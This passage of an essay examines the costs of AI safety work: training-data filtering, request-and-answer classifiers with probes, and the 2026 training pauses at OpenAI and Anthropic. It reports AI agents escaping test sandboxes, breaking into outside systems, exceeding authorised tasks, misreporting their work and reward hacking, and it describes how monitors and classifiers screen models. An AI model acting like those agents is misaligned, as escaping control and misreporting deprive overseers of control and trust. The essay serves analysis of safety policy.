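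A classifier, a small model that sorts documents into two groups, then checks the remaining 8%. It scores each document from 0 to 1 for how likely it is to contain the unwanted knowledge. The researchers trained it on about 198,000 labelled documents. They had another model rewrite some of these as lectures, exams and articles, so that the classifier would also recognise the subject outside scientific papers. They set the cut-off at 0.0105, low enough to discard a document on slight suspicion, because they preferred losing harmless text to keeping dangerous text.

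A news story about a flu outbreak might contain two of the listed terms. A filter that used only the word search would delete it, but the classifier could keep it. In a test on labelled documents, the word search caught 98% of the relevant ones, but only 44% of the documents it flagged were relevant.

### What the filtered models knew

The researchers trained several 6.9-billion-parameter models from scratch on 550 billion tokens of text. The last 50 billion tokens came from a separate collection with more scientific and instructional material. The researchers trained one model on unfiltered text and the others on text that had gone through different versions of the filter.

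To measure dangerous knowledge, the researchers used a public multiple-choice test of weapons-related biology that does not itself explain how to make a weapon. A model can score 46% on it by always choosing the longest answer, so they removed 405 questions that three other models had answered correctly from the answer options alone, leaving 868. They also ran a harder version in which the model never sees the four options together, and its answer is the option to which it assigns the highest probability.

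| Filter | Dangerous knowledge, options shown | Dangerous knowledge, options hidden | General ability, average of four tests |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 43.0% | 36.3% | 56.1% |
| Word search only | 35.4% | 24.4% | 55.5% |
| Word search, plus the classifier for the final collection | 34.0% | 26.8% | 57.9% |
| Word search and classifier throughout | 35.3% | 25.7% | 57.4% |

Guessing scores 25% on both versions of the dangerous-knowledge test. The filtered models scored about 25% when the options were hidden. When the options were shown, they kept half or slightly more of the unfiltered model's lead over guessing, possibly because the options give clues.

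General ability hardly changed. Two of the filtered models scored higher than the unfiltered one. Removing text is unlikely to have caused this, but ordinary variation between training runs could have, or the scientific documents that the researchers added to replace some of what they removed. Their claim of no net loss excludes biology, so a developer whose customers include biologists would want to test that subject separately.

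The largest gain was in resistance to fine-tuning. The filtered models withstood 10,000 steps on about 300 million tokens of relevant scientific text, more than ten times what the best earlier safeguards could take. O'Brien and colleagues caution that someone equipped to run a hundred steps could run thousands more at little extra cost, so computing would not stop them for long. Good training text might be harder to get. The collection used in the test cost more than $200,000 to make, though it covers other subjects as well as biology.

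### The cost for one model

Training one of these models took about 3.14 × 10^22 arithmetic operations. Building the two-step filter and running it on all the data took 2.62 × 10^20, or 0.83% of that. A version that used the classifier only on the final collection took 0.61% of the operations used in training.

Of the 0.83%, about 0.58% went on building the filter, which meant labelling and rewriting examples and training the classifier. A developer does this once for each subject it wants to remove and can then reuse the filter. Only the other 0.25%, the cost of running the filter over the documents, recurs with each model.

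It also becomes relatively smaller as models grow. By the researchers' estimate, training takes about 8.32 × *P* × *D* operations, where *P* is the number of parameters and *D* the number of tokens. The classifier's work grows with the amount of text but has nothing to do with the size of the model that will learn from it. If it needs *k* operations per token of the collection, its share of the training cost is

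*kD* ÷ (8.32 × *P* × *D*) = *k* ÷ (8.32 × *P*).

The amount of text cancels out. A model with ten times the parameters would therefore pay a tenth of the share, or about 0.025%.

Counting operations probably understates the filter's cost, though. The filtering run kept 80 processors occupied for about a day and a half, or 2,880 processor-hours. Training one model took 15,632, so filtering added 18% to the processor time. Operation counts leave out work on ordinary processors and any time the expensive ones spent waiting, but a company that rents machines by the hour pays for both. This was a research team's first attempt, and an engineering team could surely waste less.

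Neither figure includes the cost of the expert labels, which the team got free from the people who made the test. A developer that wanted to remove a subject with no published labelled examples would first have to pay specialists to produce them.

The developer also loses some useful text to the filter. The word search alone removed 8.42% of the web documents, around 35 million, and most were probably harmless. Using the classifier with a cut-off of 0.5 removed 0.94%, but a looser filter lets more dangerous text through. *Beyond Data Filtering* (2025) describes this trade-off as inevitable when labels are imperfect. One reason is that otherwise useful documents often contain harmful passages. *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering* (2026) explores removing individual tokens instead of whole documents, which could keep more of the useful text.

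If a developer later decides that its filter missed something, it has to train the model again, which is expensive. Because filtering takes effect only through training, it does nothing for models that already exist.

### Where filtering stops working

A filtered model can still use knowledge that someone gives it. When O'Brien and colleagues gave filtered models a relevant scientific summary, the models answered questions about it well. So filtering protects less when a model can search for the missing information. The researchers point out that a company running its own service could benefit from this by keeping the knowledge out of the model and letting only trusted users connect the model to a restricted library.

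Adding a second safeguard, circuit breaking, reduced this weakness. It trains the model so that its internal processing breaks down when the unwanted subject comes up. A developer that used both safeguards would pay a further cost for each model.

Filtering also seems better at removing knowledge than at preventing bad behaviour. Other researchers found that models trained without abusive and otherwise harmful text were sometimes easier to push into bad behaviour. O'Brien and colleagues suspect that precise facts come from a small number of documents, so removing those documents removes the facts, whereas a model needs no rare knowledge to be abusive. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* similarly concludes that filtering appears to work better on broad fields of knowledge than on narrow behaviours.

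The evidence comes from small, text-only models that the team did not try to make competitive. It trained them only until the unfiltered version answered half of the original test correctly. Scores on a knowledge test are also an indirect measure of whether a model could help someone make a weapon, and more determined fine-tuning than the team's might succeed.

The team expected that teaching the models false biology would strengthen the filter, so it had a commercial model rewrite the papers with errors in them. The errors brought no clear benefit, and training on them often raised the filtered models' scores. A company would have had little reason to publish this failure, but now that it is public, other developers can avoid paying to repeat the experiment.

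*DETER* (Glarou and Jaggi, 2026) improves on the method by combining filtering with extra training steps that push the model away from the unwanted subject, for which the study used medical knowledge as a stand-in. In a model with one billion parameters, undoing this took over 20 times as much fine-tuning text as undoing filtering alone. The extra steps would raise the cost per model by an amount that depends on how many a larger model needs. Finding that out also costs money, so publishing *Deep Ignorance* did not end the research cost.

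### Which developers say they filter

*Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering* reports that most frontier developers use a basic form of data filtering as part of their safety work. OpenAI has made the clearest statement about biological weapons, saying that it filtered hazardous biosecurity knowledge out of the training data for its open-weight gpt-oss models. It reused the filters it had built for GPT-4o, a 2024 model. OpenAI therefore paid to build the filters once and applied them to a later model, which fits the division between building and running a filter. Because it had these filters before *Deep Ignorance* appeared, OpenAI did not need public research to discover the idea.

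Other statements are vaguer. For GPT-5, OpenAI describes reducing personal information and using classifiers to help keep out harmful or sensitive content, such as sexual material involving minors. O'Brien and colleagues reviewed what developers had published and found that several mentioned filtering for harmful content, but none gave precise details of what it had removed, how it had done so, how much it had removed or how well the filtering had worked. Several companies may therefore have paid separately to build similar filters, which is the duplication Arrow warned about.

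An openly published filtering method is most useful to a developer that has no filter yet, but even that developer may not use it. The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026), published 15 months after *Deep Ignorance*, describes removing duplicates, personal data and sexual content from the training text. The developer lists detection of individual harms as work for future models but gives no reason for waiting. Computing for a filter like O'Brien's would have been a small part of its training bill, so the obstacle was more likely staff time, worry about losing useful text, or other priorities.

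### Screening requests and answers

Anthropic developed the other method with its own money. AISI helped test both generations of the method, and CAISI helped with the newer one, but neither paid for the research. The method is a useful example because Anthropic published what it costs to run, which few companies do.

*Constitutional Classifiers* (Sharma, Tong and colleagues, 2025) describes a method that starts with a written list of what the system should allow and block, called a constitution. For example, the list allows explaining school chemistry but not helping someone obtain restricted chemicals. A language model without safety training writes thousands of example requests and answers for both categories, and software translates and rephrases them to add variety. The researchers then train two classifiers, both language models, on the results. One reads each request. The other reads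 the answer as the model writes it, updates its score after every token, and cuts the answer off if the score gets too high.

A constitution is easier to change than a filter, which Sharma and colleagues cite as an advantage of their method. If a new danger appears, the developer can add a rule, generate new examples and retrain the classifiers without changing the main model. But the developer can screen only the traffic that passes through its own service. Once it releases a model, it can't control what runs beside that model, so classifiers suit companies that don't offer their models for download.

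No tester in the trial got full answers to all ten forbidden questions, but the prototype was too strict to sell. Its classifiers were versions of Claude 3.5 Sonnet, the same model they guarded, and they refused about 44% of the traffic on Anthropic's chat service.

For the improved version, which covered only chemical weapons, the researchers used the smaller Claude 3.5 Haiku, wrote a much longer list of permitted subjects, and adjusted the thresholds. This version blocked more than 95% of a large set of automated attempts to extract forbidden information, compared with 14% for the same model without classifiers. It increased the computing needed to serve users by 23.7%, which Sharma and colleagues estimated by applying the cost of each token to a sample of real traffic.

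### From 23.7% to about 1%

Cunningham, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *Constitutional Classifiers++*, made the system cheaper to run and harder to get past in three stages. In the first, they replaced the two classifiers with a single one that reads the answer together with the request. This improved protection but used 50% more computing, because the larger of the two models now had to read everything.

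They then put a smaller classifier in front, which reads all the traffic and passes about 10% to the larger one. It doesn't need to be very accurate, because a mistake only leads to a second check, not a refusal. Together with newer models and better engineering, this reduced the computing by a factor of 5.4.

The last reduction in computation came from a probe, a simple formula applied to the main model's internal signals as it writes. The model computes those signals anyway, so the probe adds very little work. In an example from Cunningham and colleagues using two of Google's open models, a probe on the larger one would take about 377,000 operations per token, while running even the smaller one as a classifier would take about 8 billion, some 21,000 times as many. The finished system uses the probe to check all traffic, sends about 5.5% of it to a classifier, and combines the two scores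 to decide the outcome.

| Design | Computing for screening (2025 design = 100) | Share of traffic refused |
|---|---|---|
| 2025 design, rebuilt for comparison | 100 | 0.073% |
| One classifier for request and answer | 150 | 0.038% |
| Small classifier first, then a larger one | 27.8 | 0.036% |
| Probe first, then a classifier | 3.5 | 0.050% |

Testers also found fewer serious failures, with one in about 198,000 attempts on the finished system compared with 13 in 695,000 on the rebuilt 2025 design. One failure is too few to give a reliable rate, though the direction is encouraging.

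Anthropic estimates in *Next-generation Constitutional Classifiers* that applying the system to Claude Opus 4.0's traffic would add roughly 1% to computing costs. That agrees with the table, since 3.5% of 23.7% is about 0.8%. But Opus 4.0 was expensive to run, so the same screening would be a larger share of a developer's bill for a smaller, cheaper model.

Other developers can copy the design but not the finished product. Sharma and colleagues left out some details to protect the system's security. A company that wants something similar has to write its own rules, generate examples, train the classifiers and choose the thresholds. The probe reads the signals of one particular model, so the developer has to train a new probe for each model it releases. A company that rents access to someone else's model usually cannot see those signals, so it would have to use the more expensive design, which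 has no probe.

Testing costs money too. Anthropic paid $95,000 in rewards during the trial of the prototype, which had an estimated 183 active participants. The finished 2026 system went through about 1,700 hours of testing. Each new design needs new tests, because results for an old design are weak evidence about its replacement.

### Harmless requests that get refused

Every screen blocks some users who meant no harm, and those users may stop using the developer's product when they don't get an answer. This is a performance tax in Leike's sense, although it isn't part of the computing bill.

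Sharma and colleagues' improved version raised the refusal rate by 0.38 percentage points, or about 19 more conversations in a sample of 5,000. Cunningham and colleagues tested the finished 2026 system for a month on Claude Sonnet 4.5 traffic, where it refused 0.05% of queries. They ran it as a "shadow deployment", which normally means that the system records its decisions without acting on them.

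Anthropic describes the change as an 87% drop in refusals, but that compares two different tests. One counted conversations and the other counted queries, and they used different rules and models. Cunningham and colleagues' rebuilt version of the older design refused 0.073% of production traffic. The design that uses the least computing refused 0.050%, so the comparable drop is about a third. The two designs before it refused only 0.036% and 0.038%, so part of the saving in computing came with more refusals for users.

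The number of people a screen wrongly refuses depends on what it covers and how strict the developer makes it. When Sharma and colleagues also applied their improved methods to a broader constitution, covering biological, radiological and nuclear weapons as well as chemical ones, the screen wrongly refused about 1.74% of traffic. To set the strictness, they looked for the thresholds that caught the most attacks while keeping wrong refusals below fixed limits on several sets of ordinary questions.

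The average rise in wrong refusals, 0.38 points, probably understates the effect on research chemists. Most people never ask about chemistry, so a screen for chemical weapons almost never affects them. Sharma and colleagues acknowledge that wrong refusals rose more noticeably on questions related to chemistry.

Biologists can have the same problem. *BioFirewall* (2026) reports tests of three Claude models on genetic sequences, some of which encode toxins. Claude Sonnet 5 refused 38% of the harmless sequences, Claude Opus 4.8 refused 7%, and Claude Haiku 4.5 refused almost none. Sonnet 5 and Opus 4.8 each refused roughly 80% of the toxins, while Haiku 4.5 refused none. These figures may reflect the models' training as much as any separate classifier. But Sonnet 5 and Opus 4.8 come from one company and refused a similar share of the toxins, so the large gap between them on harmless sequences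 suggests that many of the refusals were avoidable.

### The two overheads in the invented example

In the invented example from the start, a safety method costs $50 million to discover and $2 million to fit to each model, and Developer A's computing bill is a hundred times Developer B's. The table uses Anthropic's two figures in place of the assumed running cost of 3%.

| Cost in the year, $ million (invented, except the percentages) | A at 23.7% | A at 1% | B at 23.7% | B at 1% |
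|---|---|---|---|---|
| Discovering the method | 50 | 50 | 50 | 50 |
| Fitting it to one model | 2 | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| Running it | 2,370 | 100 | 23.7 | 1 |
| Total if the developer pays for everything | 2,422 | 152 | 75.7 | 53 |
| Total if the discovery is free | 2,372 | 102 | 25.7 | 3 |
| Share of the cost that a free discovery removes | 2% | 33% | 66% | 94% |

If screening adds 23.7% to the cost of serving users, getting the discovery for free makes almost no difference to A, which would still pay $2.4 billion a year. B is better off, but its screening bill would still equal about a quarter of what it spends on serving users, and a company that size might well go without screening. At 1%, B's running cost is so low that the $2 million for fitting becomes its largest remaining expense, while A still has to pay $100 million a year.

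The research that reduced the overhead would save A $2.27 billion a year, which is reason enough for A to fund it without a grant, as Anthropic did. B would save $22.7 million a year. If finding the cheaper design also cost B $50 million, B would need more than two years to recover the money, and the design might be out of date by then. B therefore depends on a public funder or a larger rival to publish the design. A grant could help B by paying for an open version that includes the examples and code Anthropic did not release.

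The table leaves out refused requests. Suppose A's sales equal its computing bill of $10 billion, and each wrong refusal loses it the price of one request. Refusals would then cost A $38 million a year at the 2025 rate and $5 million at the 2026 rate, both much less than the computing for screening. But a chemist who gives up on the product takes all their future requests elsewhere. With the newer system, refusals would cost A more than screening does if each wrong refusal lost it more than 20 requests' worth of sales.

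## The training pauses of 2026 and the cost of delay

A developer can estimate in advance how much computing filtering and screening will use. The cost of delay, which Leike counted as a separate tax, is harder to estimate. In 2026 OpenAI and Anthropic both paused some of their training to improve their safeguards, and OpenAI also held back releases. None of the grants described so far would have covered the cost of these delays.

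### OpenAI's two pauses and a shelved release

In July 2026, OpenAI's agents escaped a test environment and broke into Hugging Face's systems. Soon after, OpenAI found early signs that its next model, GPT-6 Astra, might reach the "Critical" level in its safety framework. A model at that level can find and exploit unknown flaws in well-protected systems without a person guiding each step.

On 18 August, in *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), OpenAI disclosed that it had paused reinforcement learning (RL) for two weeks on its latest models intended for release. RL is the stage of training in which a model practises tasks and earns rewards for success. OpenAI paused it to harden its training environments and extend its monitoring. Smaller-scale training and customer-facing work continued (Fortune, 2026), but some work was delayed for more than two weeks.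 The largest planned RL run stayed on hold until 28 August, and OpenAI was still holding back some smaller experiments on 1 September, according to *Path to Astra* (2026).

OpenAI also delayed Astra itself, which it released on 3 September. Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026) noted that the release date had been unclear even before the delay, so outsiders cannot tell how late the model was.

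The second pause was wider. On 20 September an agent in a training run found a gap in the filter meant to keep it off the internet and reached a public chatbot. OpenAI stopped that run, then paused all other training, evaluation and tool use by its most capable models until it had confirmed the repair and retested its defences. IANS's *OpenAI pauses training, evaluation of top AI models* adds that the company would not resume training the model involved, so it probably lost much of its spending on that model.

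This pause ended on 1 October, according to *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026), a Reuters report in The Straits Times, though OpenAI didn't announce that training had resumed until 23 October. The company says the pause lasted 11 days, according to The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns*.

OpenAI separately shelved the October release of GPT-6.1 Astra because, in internal tests, the model went beyond its authorised tasks and sometimes misreported what it had done. A different model reached the chatbot, according to Mint's *OpenAI pauses GPT-6.1 Astra release over safety concerns*. GPT-6.1 Astra was better at persisting with difficult tasks, but OpenAI had to weigh this against the risk of unauthorised actions. "For anything regarding safety and alignment, there's a trade-off," said Saachi Jain, its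 head of safety systems, as quoted by Rai (2026) in *OpenAI shelves next-gen GPT-6.1 Astra model release over safety concerns*. Neither report gave a new release date.

### Anthropic's pauses and its 150 engineers

Anthropic paused its higher-risk RL environments, the simulated settings in which models practise, for several weeks to install a monitor that blocks escape attempts. The pause followed three incidents in which Claude models gained unauthorised access to real computer systems during tests. Most RL had resumed by 31 August, when the company published *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026), but some environments were still waiting for a manual review or a better monitor. Anthropic had also stopped outside organisations from running cyber evaluations of its unreleased models until they adopted stricter rules, and those evaluations have since resumed.

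The best-known number from this episode is the roughly 150 product engineers whom Anthropic moved to security, reliability and privacy work, but that effort began before the summer's training pauses. Anthropic dates it to early April, when its security team judged that the company's exposure to attack was growing faster than its defences, and Fortune (2026) also gives April as the start. Axios' *Anthropic paused some AI training after Claude took unauthorized actions* (2026) mentions the move alongside the pauses, which makes it look like a response to them.

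The pause affected more than the 150 engineers. Some researchers left pretraining and RL to work on safeguards, and product teams stopped developing most new features. Each team had to meet set security criteria before returning to its old work, and most had done so by early summer.

Anthropic had already lost time to safety work in less visible ways. In February it discarded three days of training on Claude Mythos Preview after seeing signs of reward hacking, in which a model earns rewards without doing the task. In April it froze changes to its RL environments for about a month and flagged more than 10% of the environments for problems. Freezing changes is less disruptive than halting training, but it still kept the teams that build environments from adding new ones.

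### A formula for the loss

Suppose a developer waits *d* weeks and its closest rival waits *r* weeks. A simple formula for the developer's loss is

loss = *d* × (*uK* + *W* + *M*) + *V* × *q*(*d* − *r*).

The first part grows with each week of delay. *K* is the weekly cost of the computers reserved for the delayed work, and *u* is the share of them not put to other use. *W* is the weekly value of what staff would otherwise have produced, minus the value of what they do instead. *M* is the weekly profit the new model would have added to what the old one earns.

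The second part is the future profit lost to rivals. Here *q*(*d* − *r*) is the number of customers who leave for good because the developer has fallen *d* − *r* weeks behind, and *V* is the average future profit from each of them. If the rival waits just as long, *d* − *r* is zero and nobody leaves for this reason.

| Term | What is public | What is not |
|---|---|---|
| *d*, length of the delay | Two weeks for much of OpenAI's paused RL, then 11 days in September | How late Astra was, and how long GPT-6.1 Astra will wait |
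| *K* and *u*, idle computers | More than 100,000 processors in Astra's training run | What they cost, and how many stood idle |
| *W*, staff | About 150 engineers moved at Anthropic | Their pay, how many researchers moved, and the value of the postponed features |
| *M*, delayed sales | Nothing | The companies' sales forecasts |
| *V* and *q*, lost customers | Nothing | How many customers left, and what they were worth |
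| *r*, the rival's delay | The pauses that companies announced | Any that they did not |

If a run on 100,000 processors, the count given in Axios' *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts* (2026), stopped for two weeks and nothing else used the machines, 33.6 million processor-hours would be wasted. The real figure for August could be much lower, because the pause "did not halt all research", according to OpenAI, and a company short of computing power has good reason to give idle machines to another team. OpenAI acknowledges "great cost and delays to frontier research" but gives no amount, so any total in dollars would be a guess.

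The formula also assumes that a delay affects only one model, so the developer loses *d* weeks of *M* once. If every later model also slips by *d* weeks, the developer loses *d* weeks of each later model's added profit as well, and a short pause becomes expensive. The large run that OpenAI held until 28 August was for future versions of Astra, so the delay may have carried over to later releases. OpenAI could reduce the loss by making up the time elsewhere in its schedule.

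### How research could shorten a pause

A research grant can affect *d*. During a pause, a developer has to find out what went wrong, fix it and gather enough evidence to start again. Some of this work is useful only to that developer. OpenAI reviewed its research workloads one by one to decide which could safely resume, and the gap that the agent found in September was in the company's own network controls, so published research could hardly have revealed it.

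Other repairs are useful to many companies. Before restarting in October, OpenAI had teams of AI agents try to break out of its restricted environments. The agents escaped through previously unknown flaws in open-source software and through OpenAI's own configuration errors. During these tests, OpenAI found a flaw in Brotli, a data compression tool that many web programs use. Brotli's developers had corrected the underlying code in February, before anyone knew it was a security problem, but had not released a new version. They released one after OpenAI reported the flaw, so the fix is now available to every Brotli user.

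A public funder could pay for such searches before an incident forces a developer to stop. ARIA's call for verified security software has a similar purpose, because verified components should need less testing during a pause.

AI developers also share the problem of checking the training itself. By spring 2026, Anthropic was producing RL environments faster than its systems could vet them, and human reviewers sometimes dismissed correct warnings as false alarms. To see how much this mattered, the company deliberately trained a model on 80 real environments in which models could cheat. In simulations, the model tried to escape its sandbox and attack other systems. The same model before this training, and several of Anthropic's public models, did not misbehave to the same degree. Other developers can use this result to check environments that allow cheating first, without repeating the experiment.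 A cheap, accurate automatic checker would help them more, and might have shortened Anthropic's month-long freeze.

Monitoring costs continue after the pause. OpenAI now requires monitoring for RL and evaluations that involve tools, for models at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol, Astra's predecessor. Simple detectors check the model's internal activity at every token and pass suspicious cases to more expensive systems, much as Anthropic's probe passes traffic to a classifier. OpenAI estimates that this adds roughly 20% to the computing used to run the monitored models, though the overhead varies a lot between workloads. Anthropic's classifiers became far cheaper to run after their first version, so OpenAI's overhead may fall too.

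Research might save the most time by speeding up the evidence that a model is safe enough to train or release, but fast evidence can mislead. OpenAI built a test from the hardest tasks in the evaluation that had led to the Hugging Face break-in, to see whether a model would attack the surrounding security systems instead of doing the task. GPT-5.6 Sol, without its production safeguards, tried to do so in 56% of tests, and Astra never did. But Mint reports that AISI found Astra more likely than Sol to carry out unauthorised attacks on a simulated software supply chain. Both results can be right because the tests put the models in different situations, so a developer that had run only the first test would have been too confident in Astra's safety.

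Better tests can also make a delay longer. If OpenAI had tested GPT-6.1 Astra less well, it might have released the model in October. The public gains when a test catches a problem like this, but *d* goes up for the developer. A grant for better testing therefore does not always lower the developer's costs, even when the money is well spent.

### Why waiting alone stays expensive

If research cuts the time needed for safety work by a share *s*, the developer waits (1 − *s*)*d* weeks. If its rival does no such work, *r* is zero and the developer is still (1 − *s*)*d* weeks behind. With invented numbers, a faster test that cuts the wait from four weeks to one leaves the developer a week behind a rival that ran no test. The method may be free to both, but the rival has no commercial reason to use it if it can release its model without testing.

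A government could in theory also pay developers for lost sales, but it would have to rely on each developer's own figures for *M* and *V*, which nobody else can check. It would pay the most to the developer that expected the largest profit from an unsafe model, and the rival would still have the newer product.

Anthropic once committed to pausing training if its models' capabilities outgrew its ability to control them. It withdrew the commitment in February 2026, and its argument depended on what happens when one developer pauses for safety and others do not. It still paused some training that summer, so competition does not prevent every pause. But these pauses were short and partial, and they followed embarrassing incidents. A longer pause based on evidence that only the company had seen would be much harder to justify to investors.

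Helen Toner, a former OpenAI board member, saw OpenAI's August pause as a good sign. In her view, pacing means developers give themselves enough time to meet reasonable safety standards, by choice or because they have to. Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026), which reports her comments, warns that market pressure will affect how long such efforts last.

A rule that makes all developers wait until they meet the same standard deals with the competitive loss more directly. If the rule makes *r* equal to *d*, no developer falls behind, however long the wait. This may have partly happened by accident in August, when Anthropic's pause probably overlapped with OpenAI's hold on its largest run, so that each lost less ground to the other than if it had paused alone.

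The rest of the loss would remain, since computers would still stand idle and some sales would still come later. *M* would be smaller, though, because part of the profit from a new model comes from customers who would otherwise have gone to a rival. A fixed waiting period would also waste the time of developers that were ready early. A better rule would require specific evidence of safety and let each developer proceed once it has that evidence. Publicly funded tests would be especially useful under such a rule, since they would shorten the wait for every developer and make the rule cheaper to obey.

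Anthropic has called for a "lawful, verifiable, effective mechanism for coordinated pacing". Competition law generally restricts agreements between rivals to hold back their products, so a lawful mechanism probably needs governments to act. The companies also have an interest in the outcome, since a rule that slows everyone equally protects whoever is already ahead. A government can bind only the developers within its reach, so if a developer's closest rival is outside the rule, *r* is still zero and the competitive loss is as large as before.

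## Which developers receive the results

Published research crosses borders more easily than regulation does, but it does not reach every developer. To use a publicly funded result for free, a developer needs permission, which depends on the licence, the owner and any membership rules. Someone must also have disclosed the result in enough detail to copy. The developer needs the staff, computing power and prior knowledge to apply it, and the result has to work on the developer's own models, which may be far larger than those the researchers studied. A funder can secure permission and disclosure through the terms of a grant, but has much less influence over whether a developer can apply the result or whether it works on that developer's models.

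### Permission and disclosure

Companies cannot always use a published method for free. Since 1980 the Bayh–Dole Act has let American universities own patents on discoveries they make with public money. *A theory of the US innovation ecosystem* (Arora, Belenzon and Patacconi, 2018) reports that universities' patent filings rose from about 5,000 in 1995 to more than 20,000 in 2015, while their licensing income grew from less than $600 million to almost $2 billion. A university with an NSF grant could therefore publish a safety method and still charge companies to use it. It might struggle to collect, because it could rarely find out what a company does in its training runs. It is unclear how often universities patent safety methods.

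Open-source licences remove much of this risk. Apache 2.0, which AI Forge encourages, covers contributors' patents on the code as well as their copyright. Inspect's MIT License does not mention patents, but a public institute that gives its software away has little reason to charge for the ideas in it.

Most funders have weaker rules about disclosure. ARIA's cybersecurity call and AISI's older grant scheme require recipients to release certain outputs. The Alignment Project, the NSF and AI Forge rely more on researchers' wish to publish, which is strong for successful methods but weaker for code and failed experiments. Code takes time to tidy up, and a failed experiment rarely helps a career, even when other developers could learn from it. Grants could require recipients to release code and negative results at little extra cost.

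### What a developer has to know already

In *Absorptive Capacity* (1990), Cohen and Levinthal defined absorptive capacity as a company's ability to recognise the value of new outside information, assimilate it and apply it commercially. They argued that this ability depends largely on what the company already knows. For example, students who had already learned the programming language Pascal learned LISP much more effectively than students who began with LISP.

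Companies gain much of this knowledge by doing their own research. In *Innovation and Learning*, Cohen and Levinthal (1989) proposed that companies do research both to make discoveries and to be able to learn from competitors, universities and government laboratories. Nelson and Arrow had treated leaks to competitors as discouraging research. Cohen and Levinthal argued that leaks also encourage it, because a company needs its own researchers to use what leaks out.

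They tested the idea on 1,719 business units of 318 American companies. Research managers had rated, on a seven-point scale, how relevant each of 11 sciences was to technical progress in their industry. If companies do research to learn, a relevant science should raise their spending more when its findings are less tailored to their needs. Basic sciences such as physics are less tailored than applied ones such as metallurgy, and the results matched the prediction. One more point of relevance was associated with research spending that was higher by about 0.19% of sales for each basic science and lower by 0.08% of sales for each applied science. Spending also rose more with the importance of universities as a source of knowledge than with that of equipment suppliers, who design their products for the companies that buy them.

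Computer science was an exception among the fields that Cohen and Levinthal classed as applied, because it affected companies' research spending about as much as some of the basic sciences did. They suggested that the field was advancing so quickly that companies had to do more research of their own to keep up. Academic research on AI safety also moves fast and is rarely aimed at one company's product, so it should be especially hard to use without in-house researchers.

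The evidence is indirect, because Cohen and Levinthal observed what companies spent, not what they learned. Companies in industries that depend on university science may spend more simply because those industries offer better opportunities for research. The spending figures date from 1975 to 1977, so the direction of the effect is more likely than its size to hold for AI developers.

In *Why do firms do basic research (with their own money)?* (1990), the economist Nathan Rosenberg argued that taking part in a research community may be the best way for a company to stay in touch with it, according to AcaWiki's summary. He expected companies to pay for basic research mainly when they could plan for the long term, as established companies often can. He also thought that where the government is the main buyer, basic research can signal a company's competence. This may be part of AI Forge's appeal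 to the eight frontier developers. Rosenberg argued from examples and did not test these ideas statistically.

By then American companies were already moving away from research. Arora and colleagues show that basic and applied research fell from 28% of corporate research and development in 1985 to less than 20% in 2015. Over a similar period, companies' patents cited their own science less and outside science more. This seems to contradict Cohen and Levinthal, since companies were doing less research themselves while using more of other people's. Arora and colleagues explain that start-ups increasingly turned university discoveries into inventions that large companies could license or buy. The start-ups still had to do the work of making the science usable, and the large companies paid for that work in the price of the inventions.

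### A small developer with a good paper

Suppose Developer B, the small company in the invented example, reads *Deep Ignorance* and wants to keep dangerous biology out of its next model. If B builds its products by adapting another company's model, it can't use the paper's filtering method, because filtering works only during pretraining. If B trains its own models, it has to choose how strict the filter should be. O'Brien and colleagues' cut-off suited their collection of text, but B's documents will be different, so someone who knows biology has to check what the filter discards.

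B must then find out whether the filter worked. An inexperienced team might run the original multiple-choice test, which rewards a model for choosing the longest answer, and conclude that the filter had failed. The paper explains this problem, but readers need to know enough about testing to see why it matters.

B could hire an expert, but Cohen and Levinthal doubted that a company can simply buy this ability. New technical staff need a long time to become useful, partly because much of what they must learn about the company isn't written down. One expert who reads papers for everyone is not enough either, since colleagues have to understand the advice well enough to act on it. Cohen and Levinthal also described "lockout", in which a company that stops investing in a fast-moving field may lose the ability to tell which new findings matter, and then sees no reason to start again.

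Suppose keeping up with safety research takes a team of five at $600,000 each, or $3 million a year (both figures are invented). If the discovery is free, the method costs B $8 million a year instead of $5 million, and the subsidy removes 86% of the full cost instead of 91%. The team costs 3% of what B spends on computing to serve its users. Developer A probably has such a team already. The same team could handle several methods, so its cost per method falls as B adopts more. But B has to pay for the team before it can adopt any, and a grant for discovery does not cover that expense, so the developers that would gain most from the subsidy are the least able to use it.

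Funders can reduce this cost by paying for usable products as well as papers. Cohen and Levinthal expected an innovation built into equipment to spread faster than one that needs expertise from its users, and the same reasoning applies to software. Inspect saved work even for the specialists at Apollo Research. B could also learn through links with universities, other companies and research consortia, which *Basic Research, Applied Research and Innovation in the Semiconductor and Pharmaceutical Industries* (Lim, 2000) treats as further sources of absorptive capacity. But these links do not replace a company's own staff. Cohen and Levinthal warned that members of joint research ventures must also invest internally to benefit from the results, so joining AI Forge would not be enough for B.

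Many small companies rent a frontier model and rely on its owner for safety. But Strauss, Moure and colleagues warn in *Real-World Gaps in AI Governance Research* (2025) that many of the safeguards in the owner's app may be missing when another company connects to the model directly. Responsibility for safety then passes to the company renting the model. The researchers found little or no published research on how widely or how well such companies add their own safeguards.

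### Access to frontier models

OpenAI considers frontier developers best placed to do alignment research that needs their models and large amounts of computing, and says independent researchers often find such work difficult. DARPA made a similar argument for AI Forge.

A funder can ease the shortage of computing. The contract that covered the pretraining runs for *Deep Ignorance* cost $476,000, so the Alignment Project's usual maximum grant of £1 million could pay for fewer than three such contracts, even with nothing spent on salaries. Those runs were tiny by frontier standards. The processors used to train Astra could supply the 15,632 processor-hours that one of the models took in under ten minutes, although the two projects may have used different types of processor.

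A grant cannot buy access to a model if its owner refuses. Strauss and colleagues list information that only the companies can see, including logs of users' requests, reports of safety incidents, fine-tuning data and the results of internal tests. They add that outsiders can use the models through an API but often cannot see the internal information that matters most for safety. Academic partnerships usually come with tight limits, and the company often has to approve publication.

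Companies' own policies are therefore part of the reason outsiders struggle to do this research. OpenAI, which points out this difficulty, also has an interest in the conclusion that follows, which leaves some of the most consequential safety research to developers. Companies have legitimate reasons to restrict access, such as protecting users' privacy and preventing theft of their models, but these reasons justify careful access better than no access.

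Strauss and colleagues want companies to disclose far more, and propose a system of tiered access to privacy-protected logs, which companies would supply through a secure connection. Verified academics could study limited samples, accredited auditors could see more under confidentiality agreements, and regulators could demand the rest. Companies and researchers would both need legal protection. The companies, which already collect these records for their own use, would bear most of the cost, and a public funder could pay the researchers who study the logs.

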